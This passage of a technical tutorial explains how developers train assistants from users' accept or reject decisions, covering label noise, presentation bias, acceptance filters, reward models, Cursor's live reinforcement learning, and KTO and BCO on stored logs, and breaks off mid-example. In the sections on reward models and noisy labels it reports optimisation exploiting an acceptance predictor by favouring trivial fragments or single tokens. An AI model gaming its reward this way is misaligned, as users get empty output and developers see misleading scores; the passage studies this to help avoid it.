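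To create training data, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write better replacements for responses that had drawn complaints. They gave it only the original request in one version and added the complaint in the other. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per version. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and to 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

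| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint improved scores on short questions in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

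They also trained the models directly on the positive and negative labels with KTO, the method for yes-or-no data. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 with LMSYS data and to 5.08 with WildChat data. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. These results are discouraging for training on raw reactions, but the labels came from a detector that missed most of the feedback, so the results depend on the detector's accuracy as well as the users' reliability.

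The results also depended on whether the reward model judging the answers was given the complaint. It compared LMSYS answers written with and without the complaint, and scored the answer written with it higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it didn't. A judge who doesn't know what the user asked for next will undervalue an answer that provides it.

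### Human labels compared with reward models

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of pairwise comparisons, against eight high-scoring reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human label in 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%.

The 25% figure is not necessarily the share of labels that are wrong, because the committee's votes can also be wrong. Reward models learn from other human judgements, so they can share a mistaken preference, and a person without that preference will look unreliable. The eight models' votes were also not unanimous on 56% of pairs.

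Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people re-examine 160 pairs and explain their choices. For pairs where no model had matched the original label, they mostly agreed with the models. So the 7.1% probably contains many real errors, but the larger group with low agreement is harder to interpret.

From the explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

- The original annotator made a clear mistake.
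- The request was highly subjective, such as one for travel recommendations.
- People used different criteria, for example preferring a direct answer or a follow-up question.
- People shared criteria but set different thresholds for how good a response had to be.
- Both responses contained harmful suggestions.
- Both responses were wrong or irrelevant.

Clear mistakes explained only 2% of the disagreements among the three new annotators, while subjective requests and differences in criteria or thresholds explained 94%. Per-user training needs those differences. The two sources of disagreement that involve a pair of bad responses don't arise when a recruiter judges single drafts.

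### What random errors cost

Suppose that each decision has the same probability $e$ of being flipped by chance, whatever the draft. If the recruiter truly approves of a share $p$ of drafts, the acceptance rate in the record is

$$a = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With a flip rate of 0.2, a true approval rate of 70% appears as 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the true approval rate, since (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. This corrects the average but doesn't identify which decisions were wrong.

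Flips also make differences harder to detect. If a user approves of 70% of short drafts and 50% of long ones, then at a flip rate of $e = 0.2$ her recorded approval rates are 62% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Because chance variation falls with the square root of the number of decisions, detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes about $1/(1-2e)^2 = 1/0.36 \approx 2.8$ times as many decisions. The multiple is 6.25 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

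Asking for three independent decisions on each draft and taking the majority reduces the error. The majority is wrong if two or three of the decisions are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10%. But estimating an acceptance rate this way takes about 4.8 times as many decisions as error-free judging would for the same precision, compared with 2.8 times for single decisions on new drafts. Repeating decisions is more useful when each label matters, as in a small test set.

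### Noise in training experiments

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how errors in preference data affect the model trained on it. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped a chosen share of them, and trained a smaller model on the result. They then measured how often the smaller model's outputs beat its outputs from before this training, on summarising Reddit posts and on dialogue.

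Gao and colleagues warn in their abstract that raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 points. Losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. When fewer than 30% were wrong, another 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons. If the 20% error rate from the three-day repeat study is typical, users make random errors at a rate where training works well but needs more data. However, Gao and colleagues simulated all their errors and trained on tens of thousands of requests, far more than one recruiter could supply.

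Later work shows that a developer could easily miss the damage from wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped some of the preference labels in Anthropic-HH and trained reward models of two sizes. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger. Yet at 10% wrong labels, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

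The Bradley–Terry model predicts part of this. Flipping 20% of the labels turns an 80% preference into a recorded 68% and shrinks the reward gap from about 1.4 to 0.75, but the better response still ranks first. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and found that the real improvement shrank as errors increased. With half the labels wrong, there was no real improvement, although the faulty reward model's scores kept rising.

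The harm from wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. But Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated in close calls did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. The results probably differ because Wu reversed every close call, which teaches a model the wrong answer, whereas Gao and colleagues made close calls unpredictable, and a model can average over unpredictable labels.

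### Systematic bias

Systematic bias has the same effect as Wu's reversed labels, because it pushes decisions in a consistent direction. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found an example on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a visitor entered a request that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between a new answer, which appeared gradually, and a stored one, which appeared at once. Across 265 texts that visitors saw both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also described the instant version as less complete and more often incorrect.

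Suppose the assistant shows short drafts instantly and long ones gradually. On reflection, the recruiter would accept 50% of each, but the instant display lowers her acceptance of short drafts to 35%. With 100 decisions of each kind, each measured rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 of each, the uncertainty falls to about 1 point, and the developer wrongly becomes almost certain that the recruiter prefers long drafts.

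The remedies for random error can make the bias worse. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 turns 35% into (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 25%, which widens the false gap from 15 points to 25. With majority voting, if the display gives her a 70% chance of rejecting a particular good draft, the majority of three such decisions rejects it 78% of the time. She would also look fairly consistent in a repeat test, because the same bias affects both decisions.

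The developer could remove this bias by choosing the display at random for each draft, so that it no longer depends on length. That works only for influences the developer has thought of and can separate from the text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that how assertive an output sounds affects how many factual errors people perceive in it. Assertiveness and flattery are part of the writing, so random assignment can't separate them from the draft the recruiter is judging.

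### Cleaning the data

Developers can try to remove or correct bad labels before training. Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that conflicted with the scores of all eight reward models. They also removed the low-agreement pairs about harmlessness, many of which contained two bad responses. They kept the other disputed pairs because these mostly reflected differences in taste. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data. However, GPT-4o was the judge, and cleaning had moved the labels closer to other models' ratings, so some of that gain may come from similarities between models' ratings.

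Using a language model to correct users' labels is risky for per-user training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that a language model with access to a user's personal information predicted her choice only 60% of the time, even where she had a strong preference. A developer who reversed every label that differed from such a model's prediction would reverse many that were right for that user.

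Gao and colleagues tried keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward. This helped when errors were concentrated among pairs with similar rewards, although the best threshold discarded more than half the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because those errors are just as common among clear cases. The filter also used the reward model that had defined the correct labels, which no developer has access to in practice.

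*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates how reliable each annotator is. It alternates between inferring the right answer to each comparison and updating its estimate of how often each annotator gives that answer. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree, so a 5–0 vote counts for more than a 3–2 vote. The method improved results on standard benchmarks, but it assumes that each comparison has one right answer, so a recruiter who consistently likes long messages when her colleagues like short ones would get a low reliability score.

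*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while preserving consistent differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the right answers better than traditional methods did. It can protect a taste that a whole group shares, but it may not protect one recruiter's unusual taste if no group shares it.

Removing inconsistent people also has side effects. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study of how harmful people rated various requests, less consistent annotators gave scores about 13 points lower out of 100. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The consistent annotators were not necessarily right, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

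### Measuring reliability before training

A developer can estimate random error by showing each recruiter some items twice. Messages she has already sent are unsuitable, so the repeats might use archived candidates, shown in a different order and without her earlier decision. The gap needs to be long enough for her to forget her choice but short enough that her needs haven't changed. If her decisions match on 68 of 100 repeated items, the rate at which random error flips her decisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.29. An estimate for one recruiter will therefore be rough, and an average across many will be more dependable. Repeating items also won't show whether she understands the question differently from the developer, because she may take "accept" to mean "good enough to edit" every time.

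Planted checks are items with a known right answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, and annotators gave them the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. For the recruiter, the developer could plant drafts with the wrong salary or job title and make sure the software never sends them. If she accepts 5 of 20 such drafts, her chance of rejecting a faulty draft is about 75%. The developer should also plant sound drafts, because someone who rejects everything would reject all the faulty drafts too. Such checks measure attention to obvious errors but little about taste. Ghafouri and colleagues report that even people who passed attention checks gave inconsistent ratings.

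The developer can also ask for a reason on a small sample of decisions. "Wrong salary" is easy to check against the job description, and "he has taken another job" shows that a rejection had nothing to do with the draft. Broader explanations are less trustworthy. Wu had 50 people choose between two AI responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of trials, and many justified the choice they hadn't made. One participant praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. If the recruiter writes down in advance that messages must be under 100 words and mention the salary, the developer can compare her later decisions with those rules.

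## Turning decisions into changes in the model

A developer can use a record of labelled decisions in three main ways. The first is to add a filter that hides outputs the user will probably reject, without changing the generating model. The second is to train a reward model to predict acceptance, then train the generating model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The third is to train the generating model directly on the decisions, either as they arrive or from a stored log.

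### Filtering outputs by predicted acceptance

The simplest change is to show fewer outputs. The developer trains a small model to predict the chance that the user will accept an output, and hides outputs that score below a threshold. This works even when the developer cannot change the generating model. Filtering suits assistants that make suggestions unasked, such as those in code editors. A recruiter who asks for a draft needs one, but when she asks for a shortlist, the assistant could still leave out candidates she would probably reject.

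Early versions of GitHub Copilot had a filter of this kind. According to Jackson and colleagues, it computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where the threshold should be. A suggestion costs the user the time she spends waiting for it and checking it. She gets that time back only if she accepts, because she then edits the suggestion instead of writing her own text. Showing it saves time on average if the chance of acceptance is above

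$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time} - \text{editing time}}$$

Suppose a draft appears instantly and the recruiter takes 30 seconds to read it. Writing her own message takes her three minutes, and fixing a draft she accepts takes one minute. The threshold is then 30 / (180 − 60) = 25%. For a colleague who takes a minute to read the draft, it is 50%.

Mozannar and colleagues used two weeks of Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Their best model of how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation, so they relied on the predicted chance of acceptance alone. Their filter first estimates the chance of rejection from the code and the programmer's recent decisions. If that chance is high enough, Copilot doesn't generate a suggestion. In less clear cases, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second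 model determines whether to show it.

On records set aside for testing, one setting hid 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. But the aggressive setting would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions programmers accepted. The accepted suggestions it hid were 0.529 × 0.087 = 4.6% of all suggestions, and programmers accepted only 22.5% in total.

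Mozannar and colleagues estimate that this setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but warn that this is probably too high. One reason is that their formula treats the 4.6% as a share of accepted suggestions, when it is a share of all suggestions. Correcting this gives a rate of (22.5 − 4.6) / 47.1, or 38%.

That evaluation replayed old records. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports on a filter in daily use at a research centre. Before the model generates a suggestion, the filter predicts from behaviour such as typing speed whether the user will accept it. The filter blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

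The filter can't explain all of that rise. In the second period, it let through 1,422 of 2,190 requests. If programmers had still wanted 18.4% of the 2,190, they would have accepted at most 403 suggestions, or 28% of those shown, but they accepted 486. Perhaps they had got used to the tool, had easier tasks, or were more patient with suggestions that interrupted them less often. Only nine people used the plug-in regularly, and the study compared two periods instead of assigning programmers to the filter at random.

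The strongest predictor in that study was how often the programmer had recently accepted suggestions. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 66,000 decisions by 113 programmers at a technology company and also found acceptance history among the best predictors. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding those labels to the predictors raised accuracy from 62% to 84%.

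A filter that relies on acceptance history can reinforce itself. If a recruiter archives several weak candidates in a row, the assistant predicts that she will archive the next one too, so it shows her fewer. It then gets no decisions on the candidates it hides, so it has no data showing that she would have liked some of them. The developer can check for this by showing a small random share of low-scoring outputs.

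### Training a reward model and optimising against it

A filter doesn't improve the drafts themselves. To do that, the developer can use the same kind of acceptance predictor as a reward model during training. The usual aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average predicted reward. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the new model, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model before training. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

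The best policy for this aim multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the assistant wrote short drafts 40% of the time, and the recruiter accepted 80% of the short drafts and 30% of the long ones. If the reward model predicts those rates correctly, a $\beta$ of 0.5 raises the share of short drafts to 64%. A $\beta$ of 0.1 raises it to 99%, so long drafts almost disappear even though she accepted 30% of them.

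This route suits cases where decisions are scarce compared with the drafts that training requires, because a reward model can score any number of new drafts without taking up the recruiter's time. The developer can also test the reward model on held-out decisions before it affects anyone. But this route demands a lot of computing resources. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that standard reinforcement learning keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a model that estimates future reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is often slow and unstable. A less demanding alternative is to generate several drafts and show the one with the highest predicted acceptance, without training the generating model further.

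Either way, the system will favour whatever the predictor scores highly, including things the user doesn't want. Mozannar and colleagues demonstrated this with correct solutions to 164 programming problems. They cut each solution off at every possible point and used an acceptance model to choose the version that programmers would be most likely to accept. Ideally, it would choose the complete solution. When the prompt already included some of the code, the model chose a version from the shortest fifth for over 60 problems and a single token for at least 40.

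A fragment contains less that could be wrong, so people are less likely to reject it. Mozannar and colleagues caution that their model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. The same thing could still happen with outreach messages, since a recruiter will find little to object to in a message that says very little.

GitHub avoids part of this problem in its next-edit feature by using a large reasoning model's grades, rather than acceptance, as the training reward. The reasoning model grades each suggested edit against written criteria, which GitHub's staff revise when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub then uses programmers' acceptance rates to decide which of the trained models to release. This method loses some of the information in users' decisions, but its reward is harder to raise with trivial suggestions.

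### Training on live decisions: Cursor's autocomplete

In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains its autocomplete model directly on programmers' decisions. They had considered a separate filter for bad suggestions, but they wanted the model itself to produce fewer of them. They used a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning.

1. The model reads the code around the programmer's cursor and either makes a suggestion or stays silent. Its choices are partly random, so it tries different things in similar situations.
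2. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion, if there is one.
3. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0.
4. Training makes choices with positive rewards more probable and choices with negative rewards less probable, in proportion to the reward.
5. Cursor releases the updated model and collects new decisions.

If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which equals $p - 0.25$. The reward for showing nothing is 0, so showing the suggestion has a higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

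A developer can set any other threshold $t$ by giving $1-t$ for an accept and $-t$ for a reject. The expected reward is then

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

With $t = 0.25$, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should stay silent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so rewards of 3 and −1 would also put it at 25%.

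The model doesn't need to calculate $p$. The policy gradient method estimates how a small change in the model's parameters $\theta$ would change the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is what the model did and $R$ is the reward it received. The term after $R$ is the direction of parameter change that makes $a$ more probable in $s$. The parameters move in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

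Suppose the model makes a suggestion in 50 of the 100 times a situation comes up, and each accept scores 0.75 and each reject −0.25. If programmers accept 40% of the suggestions, the 20 accepts add 15 and the 30 rejects subtract 7.5. The total is 7.5, so the model becomes more likely to make the suggestion, even though programmers rejected it more often than they accepted it. If they accept only 10%, the five accepts add 3.75 and the 45 rejects subtract 11.25. The total is −7.5, so the model becomes less likely to make it.

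The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning decisions about outputs from the version of the model being updated. Cursor therefore needs new decisions after each update, and releasing a version and collecting them takes 1.5 to 2 hours. That is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of requests a day, but a recruiter who makes 30 decisions a day could not supply enough by herself.

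Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If these are relative changes and programmers' activity stayed the same, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to reject. Cursor reported this result itself and pooled it across users, so it doesn't show whether any individual programmer benefited. Jackson and colleagues also didn't report how a well-tuned filter would have performed.

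Reinforcement learning doesn't always beat a simple threshold. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) uses a similar reward for a system that completes words as people type. The reward is larger for longer suggestions, which save more typing, and includes a fixed penalty for drawing the user's attention. With the paper's default settings, a five-letter completion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above about 10%. In simulations with a user who never makes typing errors, typing was no faster with reinforcement learning than with a fixed threshold on the language model's confidence.

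Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, since otherwise a single word would earn as much as a whole function.

A single threshold for everyone is a compromise. GitHub reports that some programmers found its next-edit suggestions too frequent while others wanted more, and that it is still working on adapting the feature to each programmer. A recruiter with one difficult post to fill might be willing to look through ten shortlisted candidates to find a good one, which means a $t$ of 0.1. A colleague with 30 posts to fill might want a $t$ of 0.5. The threshold doesn't matter for drafts the recruiter has asked for, because the model has to produce one and subtracting $t$ from every reward doesn't change which draft is best.

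### Training on stored decisions: KTO and BCO

Most products can't release a new model every two hours, but they can keep a log of requests, outputs and decisions. Two methods train a model directly on such a log. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) for yes-or-no labels. It is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Jung and colleagues introduced the other method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO).

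Neither needs a separate reward model. The best policy in the previous method multiplies an output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the change in an output's probability reveals its reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every output to that request. KTO and BCO use this change as an implicit reward:

$$r = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

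The implicit reward is positive if training has made the output more probable and negative if less probable. For example, suppose the recruiter accepted a draft of 100 tokens, and training has made each token 10% more probable. The whole draft is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as probable as before. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward is 0.95. If she rejected another draft of 100 tokens, and training has made each of its tokens 5% less probable, its implicit reward is −0.51.

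Training minimises a loss, a number that is smaller when accepted drafts have high implicit rewards and rejected drafts have low ones. Both methods use the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Leaving out the weights for the moment, the losses for a single draft are:

| | Accepted draft | Rejected draft |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | $1 - \sigma(r - z_0)$ | $1 - \sigma(z_0 - r)$ |
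| BCO | $-\log \sigma(r - \delta)$ | $-\log \sigma(\delta - r)$ |

The reference points $z_0$ and $\delta$ define what counts as a high or low reward. In KTO, $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved overall. The software pairs each request with a draft written for a different request, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative. If training simply made all recruiting messages more probable, the rewards of the mismatched pairs would rise too, which would raise $z_0$, and the loss on accepted drafts would hardly fall. To reduce the loss, the model therefore has to learn what sets the accepted drafts apart. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point, a model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 53.5 to 49.5.

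BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average implicit reward of accepted drafts and that of rejected drafts. If the two drafts above were the only ones, $\delta$ would be (0.95 − 0.51) / 2 = 0.22.

With these numbers, and assuming a $z_0$ of 0.20, the losses are as follows.

- KTO, accepted draft: 1 − σ(0.95 − 0.20) = 1 − σ(0.75) = 0.32
- KTO, rejected draft: 1 − σ(0.20 + 0.51) = 1 − σ(0.71) = 0.33
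- BCO, accepted draft: −log σ(0.95 − 0.22) = −log σ(0.73) = 0.39
- BCO, rejected draft: −log σ(0.22 + 0.51) = −log σ(0.73) = 0.39

Before training, every implicit reward and both reference points are 0, so each KTO loss is 0.5 and each BCO loss is 0.69. All four losses have fallen because the accepted draft has become more probable and the rejected draft less probable.

### Why these methods need no pairs

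Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for pairwise comparisons, uses the same implicit reward. For a better output with reward $r_a$ and a worse one with reward $r_b$, its loss is $-\log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$, which requires both outputs to answer the same request. Jung and colleagues prove that for any reference point $\delta$,

$$-\log \sigma(r_a - r_b) < -\log \sigma(r_a - \delta) - \log \sigma(\delta - r_b)$$

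In the example, the DPO loss is 0.21 and the two BCO losses add up to 0.79. The DPO loss is always smaller than this sum, so lowering the sum far enough forces the DPO loss down too. One BCO loss involves only the accepted output and the other only the rejected output, so the developer can average each over different drafts. If every accepted draft scores above a threshold and every rejected draft scores below the same threshold, then every accepted draft outranks every rejected one, without anyone having to compare them.

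This argument assumes that the accepted and rejected drafts answer the same mix of requests. Suppose the recruiter accepted 80 of 100 drafts to engineers and 20 of 100 drafts to managers. Most of the accepted drafts are for engineers, and most of the rejected ones are for managers. Training can then lower the loss by penalising whatever is typical of drafts to managers, including things that managers like to read.

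BCO corrects for this by weighting the rejected drafts. A small classifier estimates from the request alone how likely the recruiter is to accept a draft, and each rejected draft gets a weight equal to the odds of acceptance. The weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for messages to engineers and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for messages to managers. The 20 rejected messages to engineers then count as 80 and the 80 to managers count as 20, which matches the mix among the accepted drafts.

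To test the weighting, Jung and colleagues took accepted outputs mainly from one kind of task and rejected outputs mainly from another. When only a quarter of the training set came from requests with both an accepted and a rejected output, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse at the task that supplied the rejections, while weighted BCO made it better. The test used a small, 1.6-billion-parameter model and labels derived from an existing dataset, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is in real products.

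KTO and BCO also differ in how they treat decisions that contradict what the model has learned. If an accepted draft's implicit reward is 5 below the reference point, KTO's loss is almost flat, so the draft influences the model about 150 times less than it would under BCO. This protects the model from accidental accepts. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but important, and decisions that reflect a recruiter's unusual taste could easily be among them.

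Researchers have not settled which loss works better, and each team's experiments favour its own method. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic loss like BCO's, the mathematics score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. On one set of comparisons, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved a model only about half as much as DPO, while BCO's loss did roughly as well as DPO.

In the test most relevant to the recruiter, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one output per request, so no accepted output had a rejected counterpart. A model trained with KTO on this reduced data beat a fixed set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs, with over three times as much data. The difference is within the margin of error, but the result suggests that removing the pairs does little harm. Newer methods still build on KTO, including the one for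 code models in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026).

A developer who tries KTO should track the average implicit reward of accepted and rejected drafts separately. Ideally, only the average for rejected drafts falls. If both fall, the learning rate is probably too high. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate affects results more than any other setting.

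### When accepts greatly outnumber rejects

Suppose recruiters accept 900 of 1,000 drafts. If every decision counts equally in training, the accepted drafts outweigh the rejected ones, and the model mostly learns to repeat what it already does. The 100 rejected drafts have little influence, even though they contain most of the information about what to change.

The reference point can make this worse. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that BCO's reference point drifts towards the more common class when software estimates it from accepted and rejected drafts jointly. Suppose the average implicit reward is 1 for accepted drafts and −1 for rejected ones. If the reference point is the midpoint, 0, a typical draft of either kind has the same influence. But the average over all 1,000 drafts is 0.8. If the software uses that instead, a typical rejected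 draft is so far below the reference point that it looks already learned, and a typical accepted draft has about three times its influence. The accepted drafts together then outweigh the rejected ones by almost 29 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

Ma and colleagues solve this by keeping a separate running average for each class and taking the midpoint of the two. They developed the fix for a per-user version of BCO that uses other people's texts as rejections. Running averages also help when a batch, the group of examples that training processes together, contains no rejections. If 2% of examples are rejections and each batch has 32 examples, about half of the batches contain none.

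The usual remedy for the imbalance is to give the rarer class more weight. KTO multiplies the loss on accepted drafts by $\lambda_D$ and the loss on rejected drafts by $\lambda_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting these so that the total weight of accepted drafts is between 1 and 1.5 times that of rejected drafts. With 900 accepts and 100 rejects, that means each rejected draft should count six to nine times as much as an accepted one. BCO's weights for different kinds of request also need adjusting, because the odds they use are correct only when accepts and rejects are equally common. With nine times as many accepts as rejects, those odds are nine times too large.

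Extra weight also magnifies mistakes, which make up a larger share of the rarer class. If 900 of the 1,000 drafts are good and recruiters make random errors 10% of the time, they reject 90 good drafts by mistake and 90 bad ones correctly. Half of the recorded rejections are then wrong, compared with about 1% of the recorded accepts. Before giving rejections six times the weight, the developer should have recruiters recheck a sample of them.

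Too few accepts seem to be more damaging than too few rejects, because a model that learns mainly from rejections gets almost no information about what to write. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) removed varying amounts of desirable and undesirable examples from a training set and found that losing the desirable ones hurt KTO much more. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) discarded 99% of one class at a time. The KTO-trained model won 48% of its comparisons when undesired responses were discarded, but when desired responses were discarded it won only 23% and produced a lot of repetitive, meaningless text.

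The collapse can be avoided at milder ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples, increased the weight of the rest, and still got better results than DPO on the full data. But all three experiments removed labels at random from a carefully made dataset. In a real product, accepts may be common because recruiters send drafts without reading them, and reweighting can't recover what they would have decided if they had read them.

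It can make sense to give rejections less weight when most of them are guesses based on inaction. *ToolRec* (2026) trains a phone assistant's suggested queries with KTO, treating a click as an accept and a missing click as a reject. It computes one weight from the user's behaviour and another from how useful the suggestion is to the system. A click gets the larger weight and a missing click gets the smaller, so a missing click counts heavily only when both weights indicate a bad suggestion.

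Imbalance affects acceptance predictors as well. In Jiang and colleagues' test data, programmers rejected about 90% of suggestions, so a model that always predicted "reject" would have been right about 90% of the time. Their predictor was right 97% of the time on this data and 92% on a test set with equal numbers of accepts and rejects. The filter the company was using was right only 57% of the time on the original data, worse than always predicting "reject".

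Jiang et al. and Al Awad et al. both gave the rarer accepts more weight when training their predictors. This keeps the accepts from having too little influence on the predictor, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. If users accept 10% of suggestions and the weights make accepts and rejects count equally overall, a suggestion with a true 10% chance of acceptance gets a score of 50%. A threshold of 25% on that score would let through suggestions with a true chance as low as 3.6%, so the developer has to convert the scores back to true probabilities before applying a rule such as $p > t$.

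### Choosing a route

For the recruiter's assistant, a filter is a reasonable starting point for shortlists because it needs few resources and the developer can easily switch it off. For drafts, training with KTO or BCO on the pooled log makes good use of existing decisions. A reward model is worth the extra resources if the developer needs to score many more drafts than recruiters can judge. Cursor's method needs more traffic than most recruiting products have.

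| Route | Data needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by predicted acceptance | A few thousand decisions, with some of each kind | Low: a small predictor, and no change to the generating model | Hides outputs the user wanted and then gets no decisions on them |
| Reward model, then optimisation | Enough decisions to predict acceptance of new outputs | High: up to four models in memory, and often unstable training | Favours outputs that exploit the predictor, such as very short ones |
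| Policy gradient on live decisions | A large, constant supply of decisions about the current version | High: frequent releases and fast data collection | Learns from outdated decisions if releases are slow, and applies one threshold to everyone |
| KTO or BCO on stored decisions | A log of single outputs, each with an accept or a reject | Moderate: the model and a frozen copy of it | Mistakes the kind of request for the quality of the output, or neglects the rarer class |

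## Fitting the model to one user from few decisions

A recruiter who makes 30 decisions a day supplies about 600 in a working month, spread across different posts, candidates and kinds of message. That is far too few to teach a model how to write, but it may be enough to show how she differs from other recruiters, as long as the developer limits which differences the model can represent.

### A Bayesian example

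Suppose earlier recruiters fall into two equally common types. Type A accepts 80% of short drafts and type B accepts 40%. A new recruiter then has a 50% chance of being type A.

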